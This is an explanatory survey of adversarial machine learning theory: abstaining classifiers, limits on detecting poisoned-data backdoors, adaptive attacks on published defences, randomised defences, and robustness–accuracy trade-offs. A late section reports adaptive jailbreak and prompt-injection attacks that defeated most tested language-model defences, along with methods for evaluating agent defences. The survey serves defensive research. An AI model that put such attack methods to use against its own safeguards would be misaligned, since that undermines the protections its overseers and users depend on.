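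The weak point of these results is the oracle. Montasser and colleagues admit that whoever programs it has to specify the perturbation set. The people running the learning method therefore still need to know the attack, even though the method is not given this information. The paper also admits that a perfect oracle usually takes too much computation, even for simple sets.

With an imperfect attack, which is easier to get, the method keeps updating until the classifier has survived about (1/ε) log(L/δ) attacks in a row, or about 530 for L = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. The guarantee covers only the attack the developer used. In world B, suppose this attack never moves 10 below 8. The classifier with its cutoff at 7 will always survive it, but a better attack that moves 10 to 5 will break the classifier.

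The approach in the last row of the table requires no known attack before release, but the developer must notice each successful attack, see the altered input and learn its true label. All L successful attacks could also come on the first day. For large networks, the bound may be too high to be useful. A class with 2^b members has an L of at most b, so for a network with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each, this argument shows only that L is at most 800 million, though the true value may be much lower.

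### Letting the classifier abstain

In both worlds, a classifier that answered "positive" on 0, "negative" on 10 and "don't know" in between would never make a mistake. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this idea to prove a guarantee against arbitrary test inputs, without specifying a perturbation set. The attacker sees the trained classifier and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The learner then sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, and decides which to reject.

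Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no such classifier exists.

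The correct labelling is in the class and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct labelling would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. In the two-worlds example, h might have its cutoff at 7. If the attacker fills the batch with 5s, a classifier with its cutoff at 3 agrees with h on 0 and 10 but not on 5, so the algorithm rejects the 5s.

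With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm makes mistakes on at most a share ε* of the test batch and would reject at most a share ε* of the original, unaltered inputs, where

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For d = 1 and δ = 5%, ε* is about 5.4% with 10,000 examples and 0.65% with a million. Because of the square root, this guarantee requires more examples than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping mistakes and false rejections down to 1% takes about 10,000d examples instead of 100d, and a lower bound shows that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this increase.

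Both changes to the usual rules, letting the classifier abstain and letting it judge test inputs together, are necessary. A classifier that must always answer will be wrong about some inputs unlike anything in its training data. One that can abstain but judges each input separately is vulnerable to an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters, making 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified example of each letter by slightly changing one pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on a test that mixed in unfamiliar capital letters, but 77% on the test with repeated mistakes. A simplified version of their method, which learns to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both mistakes and false rejections low.

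The guarantee doesn't set a minimum for how many attacked inputs get an answer. If the attacker alters 40% of the batch, the algorithm may reject that entire 40%. This is fine for a service that sends rejected images to a human moderator, but useless for a car that has to read a road sign immediately. The two-worlds problem is as hard as before when measured by robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers. The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling belongs to the class. If the best classifier in the class has an error of 1% on both the training and the test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that mistakes and false rejections both stay below about 3.5%.

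Lechner and colleagues found that, for some classes, a learner can succeed without knowing the perturbation set or querying an attacker, but only if it is allowed to abstain.

### Detecting hidden backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues rely on training data with correct labels. An attacker who can tamper with those data may plant a backdoor, which makes the trained model misbehave whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier might read any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues conclude that a detector could not find such tampering without assumptions about the attacker, and they call this result a no-free-lunch theorem.

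In their model, a coin toss decides whether the N training examples are clean or whether the attacker has replaced a fraction γ of them with examples from another distribution. The alphabet is the set of all possible examples, and |X| is its size. The clean and tampered distributions must differ greatly, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where a distance of 1 would mean no overlap. The detector must have an error probability of at most α for every pair of distributions that meets this condition. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the alphabet is infinite, α can't be lower than 1/2, which is no better than guessing. If it is finite, the detector needs

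N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

The bound applies even to a detector that has access to all the training data and the exact clean distribution, so it also applies to one that has access only to the trained model.

Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a million possibilities, and the attacker replaces all of them with examples from a secret list of 1,000. A detector that doesn't know the list can't tell the two kinds of data apart until an example repeats, and ten draws from the list contain a repeat only about 4% of the time. A detector that knew the list could decide from a single example and would be wrong once in 2,000 cases. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the alphabet's size for the same reason that shared birthdays appear in fairly small groups.

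For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum number of training examples for several standard datasets:

| Dataset | Minimum number of examples |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST | 10^942 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease | 10^5 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |

Detection is possible when the set of possible examples, X, is small enough. A second theorem guarantees a detector whenever α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²), where N is the number of training examples. With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data replaced, about 26,500 training examples are enough for α = 0.1.

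The enormous figures for images come from requiring the detector to work for every clean distribution over every possible arrangement of pixels, and real photographs are a tiny fraction of those arrangements. The theorem also covers tampering that has no effect on the model, so the secret list in the small case might do no harm. Pichler and colleagues give one example of a harmful attack, against a detector that checks whether the data look normal along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction can flip labels and move inputs without changing how the data look along it. With half of 150 examples marked for replacement, the tampering changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector did not flag the data.

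The two results reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose any test input, but they assume the correct labelling belongs to a class of finite VC dimension and let the classifier abstain. Pichler and colleagues drop nearly all restrictions on the data and the tampering, and require the detector to answer yes or no. Their theorem does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker, for instance that the trigger is the same on every input, and they acknowledge that such detectors have worked in particular cases. Almost all published evaluations, they also note, test only models that have backdoors and do not report false alarm rates, so a detector that called every model backdoored would get a perfect score.

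## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A ranking of defences can change once the attacker knows which one is in use. In the invented example from earlier, defence A keeps 80% of inputs correctly classified against attack 1 and 20% against attack 2, while defence B keeps 30% and 70%. A tester who has only attack 1 ranks A ahead by 50 percentage points. An attacker who can pick either attack would use attack 2 against A and attack 1 against B, so B is the better defence, with 30% still correct compared with 20% for A.

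The outcome depends on who chooses first. If the attacker chooses first, attack 2 is the better choice, and the defender responds with B and keeps 70%. If the defender chooses first, B is the safer choice, but the attacker responds with attack 1 and B keeps 30%. Either side therefore gains 40 points by choosing second.

In practice the defender usually moves first, because attackers can study a system after its release. Tests with a fixed list of attacks reverse this order, because the attacks existed before the defence and the developer could adjust the defence until it stopped them.

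### An informal theorem about evidence

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues gave the name "no-free-lunch theorem" to the informal remark that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. Surviving a particular attack therefore doesn't prove that a defence is robust. The remark doesn't imply that every defence can be broken, so a truly robust defence may still exist.

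For example, one defence they studied keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump. This causes gradient masking, the same problem that made Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST models look more robust than they were.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a defence is robust when fragile defences rarely pass it. Suppose 10 out of 100 new defences are robust, and robust defences always pass. If half of the 90 fragile ones also pass, a defence that passes has only an 18% chance of being robust (10 out of 55). If only 5% of the fragile ones pass a test with a better attack, the chance rises to 69%. As developers tune their defences against a known attack, fragile ones can pass more easily, so passing becomes weaker evidence of robustness.

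### The study of thirteen defences

The remark came from a study by Tramèr and colleagues of thirteen defences for classifiers, all published at leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. By the time of the study, nearly all new defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

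"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes attacks, each adapted to its target, that got past thirteen published defences and reduced each one's accuracy well below the published figure. Most of the defences added no robustness. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The original tests had failed because some developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and others gave the attack a poor objective, so that even fully achieving it might not have fooled the model. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Some defences lowered robustness when their developers combined them with adversarial training.

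No single attack strategy would have been enough against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that people have to design them for each defence. A standard set of attacks, such as the one RobustBench uses, is therefore a useful minimum test, but a tailored attack may still lower a defence's robustness score.

This is strong evidence that published robustness figures were unreliable in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about what defences can achieve, because the thirteen defences were not a random sample and the study tested particular implementations. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of the same techniques may improve robustness.

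### Choosing a defence at random

A defender who has to move first can do better by choosing at random. Suppose the system uses defence A with probability q and defence B otherwise, and makes a new choice for every input:

- Against attack 1, it keeps 80q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 50q per cent of inputs.
- Against attack 2, it keeps 20q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 50q per cent.

The two are equal when q = 0.4, and the system then keeps 50% whichever attack it faces. The best fixed choice, B, guarantees only 30%. The 50% guarantee holds even if the attacker knows that q is 0.4, provided the attacker cannot predict which defence will handle a particular input.

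The attacker can also randomise, and using each attack half the time holds both A and B to 50%. If both sides follow these strategies, neither can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. The order of moves no longer matters, because each side can announce its probabilities without losing anything.

### Attackers who try again

The 50% guarantee is an average over single attempts. Many attackers can try again, and some need only one success. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker fails three times in a row with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%, and so succeeds at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.9%.

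Repeating an attempt helps the attacker because the defence makes a new, independent random choice each time. If half of all inputs always got through and the other half never did, the average success rate would still be 50%, but trying the same input again would gain nothing.

An attacker can resubmit the same input to a randomised classifier until the classifier mislabels it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier draws new random numbers each time and is right with probability p, it labels the input correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer every time.

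They tested this with two versions of randomised smoothing, one that drew new noise for every prediction and one that always used the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the version with new noise became less accurate than the other. This happened even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies, as in the original defence.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness contributes little to robustness on a single try, but their evidence for this is mixed. One defence they tested, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. Its robust accuracy was 88% with new noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it did as well as with new noise each time. Most of the robustness clearly did not come from randomness, but fixing the noise still lowered accuracy by 21 points,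 which is a large loss. The attack may have worked poorly against changing noise, in which case the higher figures overstate DiffPure's robustness.

The attacker's goal determines whether the average success rate or the chance of a single success matters more. A spammer who sends a million messages loses money on each one the filter blocks, so a defence that halves the number getting through is valuable. Someone who needs to get only one forbidden file past a filter can keep trying, unless the system limits attempts.

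### Why fixed classifiers may never settle the contest

Real attackers and defenders have far more than two options each. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied a game in which the defender can choose any classifier with a continuous scoring function, and the attacker can move every input up to a set distance. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best response to the other.

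The theorem assumes that there are only two classes and that the attacker pays a penalty, either for each input changed or for the distance moved. The argument is easiest to follow with the first penalty and inputs that are numbers, where the classifier labels everything above zero positive and everything else negative:

1. The attacker moves the positive examples just above zero to just below it, and the negative examples just below zero to just above it. The penalty makes it wasteful to move anything else.
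2. The strip just above zero now contains only negative examples, and the strip just below zero only positive ones.
3. The defender's best response is to change the labels of both strips.
4. The old attack now moves examples to places where the classifier gets them right, so the attacker needs a new attack, and the cycle continues.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input, is more robust than every other classifier against every attack. If a classifier did at least as well as every other against every attack, it would be a best response to the attack that hurt it most. That classifier and that attack would then form a pure equilibrium, and no pure equilibrium exists in their setting.

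Some fixed classifiers can still be better than others, and one can still have the best worst case. Defences A and B form the same kind of cycle. An attacker facing A uses attack 2, the defender switches to B, the attacker switches to attack 1, and the defender returns to A. But B has the better worst case, at 30%.

Pinot and colleagues also call one consequence for attackers "no free lunch for transferable attacks". An attack that must work against an unknown classifier does less damage than one designed for a known classifier, even after allowing for the penalty. A fixed set of attacks therefore understates the threat, however well its designers chose it.

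The penalty is crucial. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that a pure equilibrium does exist for two classes and the usual attacker, who faces no penalty for changes within the limit. Suppose the two classes form bell curves on either side of a boundary. The attacker can push every example as far as possible towards the other class, including examples that can't reach the boundary. The same boundary is still the best one, so neither the attacker nor the defender has a reason to change.

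Pinot and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic, because it alters inputs even when it gains nothing by doing so. Their objection is reasonable when attackers have to avoid detection or limit their queries. But the useless changes don't affect how many inputs the classifier misclassifies, so a defender who cares only about the worst case can ignore them. The claim that no fixed classifier is final therefore depends on whether attackers have a reason to avoid useless changes.

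### A randomised defence that lost its lead

Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better against their penalised attacker. They built a mixture by combining an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive ℓ∞ attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

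Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack in that test was badly suited to mixtures. It treated the two networks as a single blended classifier, so it could miss a change that would have fooled one of them. With a better attack, they reduced the mixture's accuracy below that of an ordinary adversarially trained network on five network designs. The original test had therefore ranked the two defences wrongly, even though its attack was adaptive.

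Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) give another reason to doubt the 55%. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, they proved that the error of a two-classifier mixture is at least the smaller of the better classifier's error and half the worse classifier's error. They say that the second network in this mixture fails on every input under attack, so half its error is 50%. The first network's error was at least 58%, so the mixture's robust accuracy can't have been above 50%.

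### When randomising helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 theorem also gives the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers beats using the better one alone. On some inputs, an attacker may be able to fool either classifier, but not both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if the share of such inputs is larger than the difference between the classifiers' errors. When it helps, the best mixture uses each classifier half the time.

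This may seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the best mixture used A with probability 0.4. The difference is that the theorem lets the attacker pick a different attack for each input. The following breakdown is consistent with all four of the original figures for A and B:

| Share of inputs | Attack 1 fools | Attack 2 fools |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | neither | both |
| 20% | both | neither |
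| 50% | B only | A only |

An attacker who picks the attack for each input always succeeds on the first two groups. On the third group, the attacker targets whichever defence the system uses more often, so using only A or only B keeps nothing. Using A with probability 0.4 keeps 40% of the third group, or 20% of all inputs, and using each defence half the time keeps 25% of all inputs. Randomising still helps, but it guarantees half as much as before.

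The theorem explains why the mixture from 2020 was a poor candidate. One of its two networks had an error of at least 58%, and the other had an error of 100%. If the first error was exactly 58%, mixing could help only if more than 42% of all inputs were vulnerable in both networks but to different changes. That is unlikely, because a change that fools one network often fools another. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend mixing classifiers that are about equally robust. They also developed a training method for such mixtures, and report that it matches adversarial training with a fraction of the computation.

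*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extended the condition to mixtures of any number of classifiers. A mixture's error is the average error of its members, minus a term that measures how much they differ in which changes to the input fool them. If one change always fools every vulnerable member at once, that term is zero and the mixture is no better than its best member.

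### Whether a fixed classifier could do as well

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, the game always has an approximate mixed equilibrium if the attacker and defender can both randomise. Some mixture of the available classifiers gets the defender as close as they like to the best possible result, and again it makes no difference who moves first.

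A small example shows the value of mixing classifiers. Half of the examples are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. One classifier calls everything below −1/2 positive, and another calls everything above 1/2 positive. Under attack, each is wrong about every example. A mixture that chooses between them at random with equal probability, still under attack, is wrong 75% of the time.

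But a classifier that calls everything negative is wrong only 50% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with two classes, there is always a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as a given randomised one. They turn the randomised classifier into a family of deterministic ones, each with its own threshold t, that answer "positive" only where the randomised classifier would do so with probability above t.

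In Meunier and colleagues' example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that is always wrong under attack. Thresholds of 1/2 or more give the classifier that calls everything negative, which is wrong half the time. The average error over all thresholds is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%, the same as the mixture's error. At least one threshold must have an error no higher than this average. Applying a threshold to a mixture of networks means running them all and taking a weighted vote, so the fixed classifier takes longer to run than the mixture.

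The theorem fails with more than two classes. Suppose there are three equally common examples, each from a different class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each one exactly halfway to either of the others. A fixed classifier has to give each midpoint one label. To protect an example, it must give that example's label to both neighbouring midpoints, which exposes the other two examples. It can therefore protect at most one of the three. A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin at each midpoint to choose between the two possible labels. It then classifies every example correctly half the time, so its guaranteed accuracy under attack is 50%, compared with at most 33% for a fixed classifier.

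*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several datasets in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error, and identifies three conditions that the arrangement of the data must meet for this to happen. Most image classifiers have many more than two classes, so randomising could in principle help them, although an attacker who can try again would still reduce the gain.

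### Testing defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models repeated many of the earlier mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original evaluations, most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero.

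The study does not rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each one's original test procedure and the results are not directly comparable. They also deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power. By their standard, a defence counts as broken even if beating it takes a day on a cluster of processors. That is the right standard for a claim of security, but a defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a day may still be worth using.

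Adaptive testing is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Programs that use little compute find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but in 2025 human experts still regularly found attacks on language models that programs had missed. So Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They recommend including people in such tests, which makes a convincing test expensive.

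They found no common test procedure across the defences they studied. Several papers from 2026 propose their own procedures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one for defences that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The attacker knows the defence's rules and designs attacks around them. Testers report the attack success rate, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks its user for approval, and how much computation the checks add. The attack success rate is not enough by itself because a check that referred every action to the user could have a very low rate and still be useless in practice.

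*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and labels the one defence for which an adaptive attack was beyond its budget. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) instead uses publicly circulating prompts and an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. This is a reasonable minimum test, because a defence that fails against public prompts has a serious weakness, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness.

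Testing a defence against both fixed attacks and adaptive ones shows how much it depends on attackers not knowing how it works. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94% of injected instructions from a fixed set, and only a modestly smaller share when a second language model designed attacks against it. The paper also proves that injected text can't authorise an action, and none of 12 adaptive attempts to make it do so succeeded. Twelve failures alone would be weak evidence, since an attack that worked 20% of the time would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. The claim therefore rests mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

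## Proofs that every defence of a given kind fails somewhere

A proof that every defence of a given kind fails on some input applies even to defences that nobody has built, but it does not show how much defences of that kind differ in quality. How much such a proof matters for a real system depends on the proof's assumptions about the data or the defence.

### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

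A classifier may be accurate on ordinary inputs because it uses information that an attacker can easily change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data every highly accurate classifier has this weakness. They used the distribution on which Tramèr and Boneh later proved that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness can conflict. In those data, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features each have mean η or −η, depending on the label. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η can give them all the means that belong to the opposite label.

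The theorem is that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. Dohmatob calls it the "Basic No Free Lunch" theorem, and cites an early version of the paper whose title began "There is no free lunch in adversarial robustness". The idea of the proof is easiest to see with p = 0.7 and 99% accuracy:

1. In 30% of ordinary examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. The classifier is wrong about at most 1% of all examples, so it sides with the strong feature in at most 1/30 of these cases.
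2. The attacker now reverses the weak features. In 70% of the attacked examples, the strong feature is right and the weak features are wrong. These look just like the examples in step 1, so the classifier again sides with the strong feature at most 1/30 of the time.
3. In the remaining 30% of attacked examples, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. To be right, the classifier has to go against both, and it then also makes mistakes on ordinary examples in which both are right. This uses up the permitted 1% of errors with less benefit than in step 2.
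4. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.7 × 1/30, or about 2.3%.

The ceiling rises as the classifier gives up ordinary accuracy:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 23.3% |
| 80% | 46.7% |
| 70% | 70% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 70% with or without the attack. If the weak features together are almost perfect, a defender can nearly reach every ceiling in the table by choosing at random between the strong feature and the weak ones. To get 90% accuracy, the defender would use the strong feature a third of the time. All of these classifiers fail on some inputs, but a defender who knows how common attacks are would have good reason to prefer one to another.

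The upper bound on robust accuracy is looser when the strong feature is more reliable. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%.

More training data would not raise these ceilings, because the proof applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The training method still makes a large difference. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, has over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy when p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d, where d is the number of weak features. Adversarial training makes the same kind of classifier ignore the weak features, so both accuracies equal p.

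They found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

At the largest perturbation limit, training on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images recovered about 5 points of ordinary accuracy but lost about 4 points of robust accuracy. Adversarial training did not always reduce ordinary accuracy. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, it raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% and left ordinary accuracy at 99%. When training images were scarce, it improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST.

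### Whether photographs force the same trade-off

In the theorem's data, examples from different classes can be arbitrarily close, because normal distributions have no outer limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is also true of real images by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two images with different labels. The datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes, grouped into broader ones). The table gives all distances in brightness steps.

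| Images | Usual attack limit | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of one test and one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack limit, so a perfectly robust classifier can exist. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, an attacked image is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore always right. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by 54 brightness steps in some pixel, while the usual attacker can change each pixel by at most 8.

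Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not inherent". They make a convincing case that classifiers without it exist for these images and attack limits. But their result doesn't give developers a way to find one, because using the nearest-class rule requires knowing every image in each class. The measurements show that a new test image is far from training images of the wrong classes, but it may be even farther from the training images of its own class.

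Their experiments confirm that the problem is handling new images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 44% on test images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. They tested it with TRADES, a form of robust training that penalises the network when a small change to the image alters its output. On SVHN, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both figures improved, so the network without dropout can't have been at the limit of what was possible. The attack in these tests took only ten steps, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

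Separation also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size can classify robustly. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, even for well-separated data, a network may need a size that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Fitting the training images robustly takes a far smaller network. The paper conjectures that this difference, rather than a flaw in current training algorithms, explains the drop in robust accuracy on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) puts more weight on the amount of training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but their result removes neither difficulty, because the number of examples in their bound grows with the VC dimension of the class, and a class of much larger networks generally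 has a much larger VC dimension.

Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They accepted that a perfect and robust classifier might exist for a given set of photographs, but argued that current models could still get some of their accuracy from features that people ignore. Training such a model to be robust would then reduce its accuracy in practice, as it did in both sets of experiments.

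### Errors that lie close to almost every input

Dohmatob's theorem covers every classifier that makes any mistakes at all, including inaccurate ones, but only if the inputs in a class satisfy a condition on how they spread out. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in one class. The condition, known as Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, is that every other distribution ν satisfies

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ))

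W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν. KL(ν‖μ) is the relative entropy, which measures how much the probabilities in ν differ from those in μ. σ acts as a noise level. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction satisfies the condition, as does a uniform distribution over a sphere for a suitable σ.

Suppose that a classifier gets a share e of the class wrong when there is no attack, and let ε* = σ√(2 log(1/e)). The theorem is that an attacker who can move inputs by a distance ε of at least ε* holds robust accuracy on the class to at most

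exp(−(ε − ε*)²/2σ²)

To see why, let ν be the class's distribution restricted to the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Its relative entropy is log(1/e), so by the condition, moving all of the class's probability into the error region takes a root-mean-square distance of at most ε*. For a classifier with 1% error, ε* is 3.03σ. Marton's blowup lemma extends this from the average input to nearly all inputs.

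For normally distributed inputs, we can calculate the limit exactly. Suppose a classifier is wrong about inputs that lie more than 2.33 standard deviations (σ) from the centre in one direction. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and contain 1% of the probability. Half of all inputs are in this region or within 2.33σ of it, and 99% are in it or within 4.65σ of it. No other error region with the same probability leaves fewer inputs within a given distance of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) states that if a region has probability α, the inputs within distance ε of it have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

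| Permitted ℓ2 change | Robust accuracy with the half-space of errors | Dohmatob's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33σ | 50% | no limit |
| 4.65σ | 1% | 27% |
| 6.07σ | 0.01% | 1% |

Dohmatob's bound is looser because it covers many other distributions, but these distances are still short in a space with many dimensions. An input with 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, typically lies about 55σ from the centre, because each number adds about σ² to the squared distance. An attacker can therefore defeat a classifier that is 99% accurate almost every time by moving inputs less than a tenth of that distance.

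Dohmatob extends the theorem to other norms, but the extension to ℓ∞ is wrong. The error, which does not affect the ℓ2 theorem, is to divide the critical distance by the square root of the number of dimensions. That would mean an attacker could reduce robust accuracy to 1% by changing each of 3,072 numbers by only 0.11σ. A classifier that is wrong exactly when the first number is more than 2.33σ above its mean is a counterexample, because changing that number by 0.11σ raises the error from 1% to only about 1.3%. Prescott and colleagues prove that, for independent normal features, an error region like this one is the hardest to reach with an ℓ∞ change, and that the attacker needs a change of 2.33σ to reach it from half of all inputs. Small changes to every feature work much better against a classifier that adds up many weak features, like the one in the theorem on accuracy.

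Some of the failures that the theorem predicts are less alarming than they sound. If two classes have normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres 4.65σ apart, the best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between them and is wrong 1% of the time. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 4.65σ can move a typical example to the other centre, where a person would probably also give it the other label. If the centres are 20σ apart, the halfway boundary has an error rate of about 10^−23, and the attacker needs to move inputs by 10σ to fool the classifier half the time. The theorem is therefore most worrying when a classifier makes noticeable errors on classes that are far apart.

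Dohmatob also tested a small network on MNIST with 98% ordinary accuracy. As the ℓ∞ limit grew, its robust accuracy fell slowly at first and then very steeply, which Dohmatob took as a sign that the theorem might also apply to real images. The evidence is weak, because an undefended network's accuracy can collapse this way whether or not the data satisfy the theorem's condition.

### Why photographs may escape the theorem

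The condition fails for any class made up of two separate clusters, no matter how large σ is. Suppose each cluster holds half the class and they are a distance D apart. To form ν, we move a small share t of the probability from one cluster to the other. The left-hand side of the inequality, the root-mean-square move, is about D√t, while the right-hand side is about 2σt, so the inequality fails when t is small enough. Photographs of cats could well form such clusters, since a close-up of a face has little in common, pixel by pixel, with a photograph of a distant cat on a lawn.

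Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all of its probability in a tiny part of the input space. This is because an input can be safe from ℓ2 changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region where the classifier gives the right label. In high dimensions, almost none of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10^−14 of its volume.

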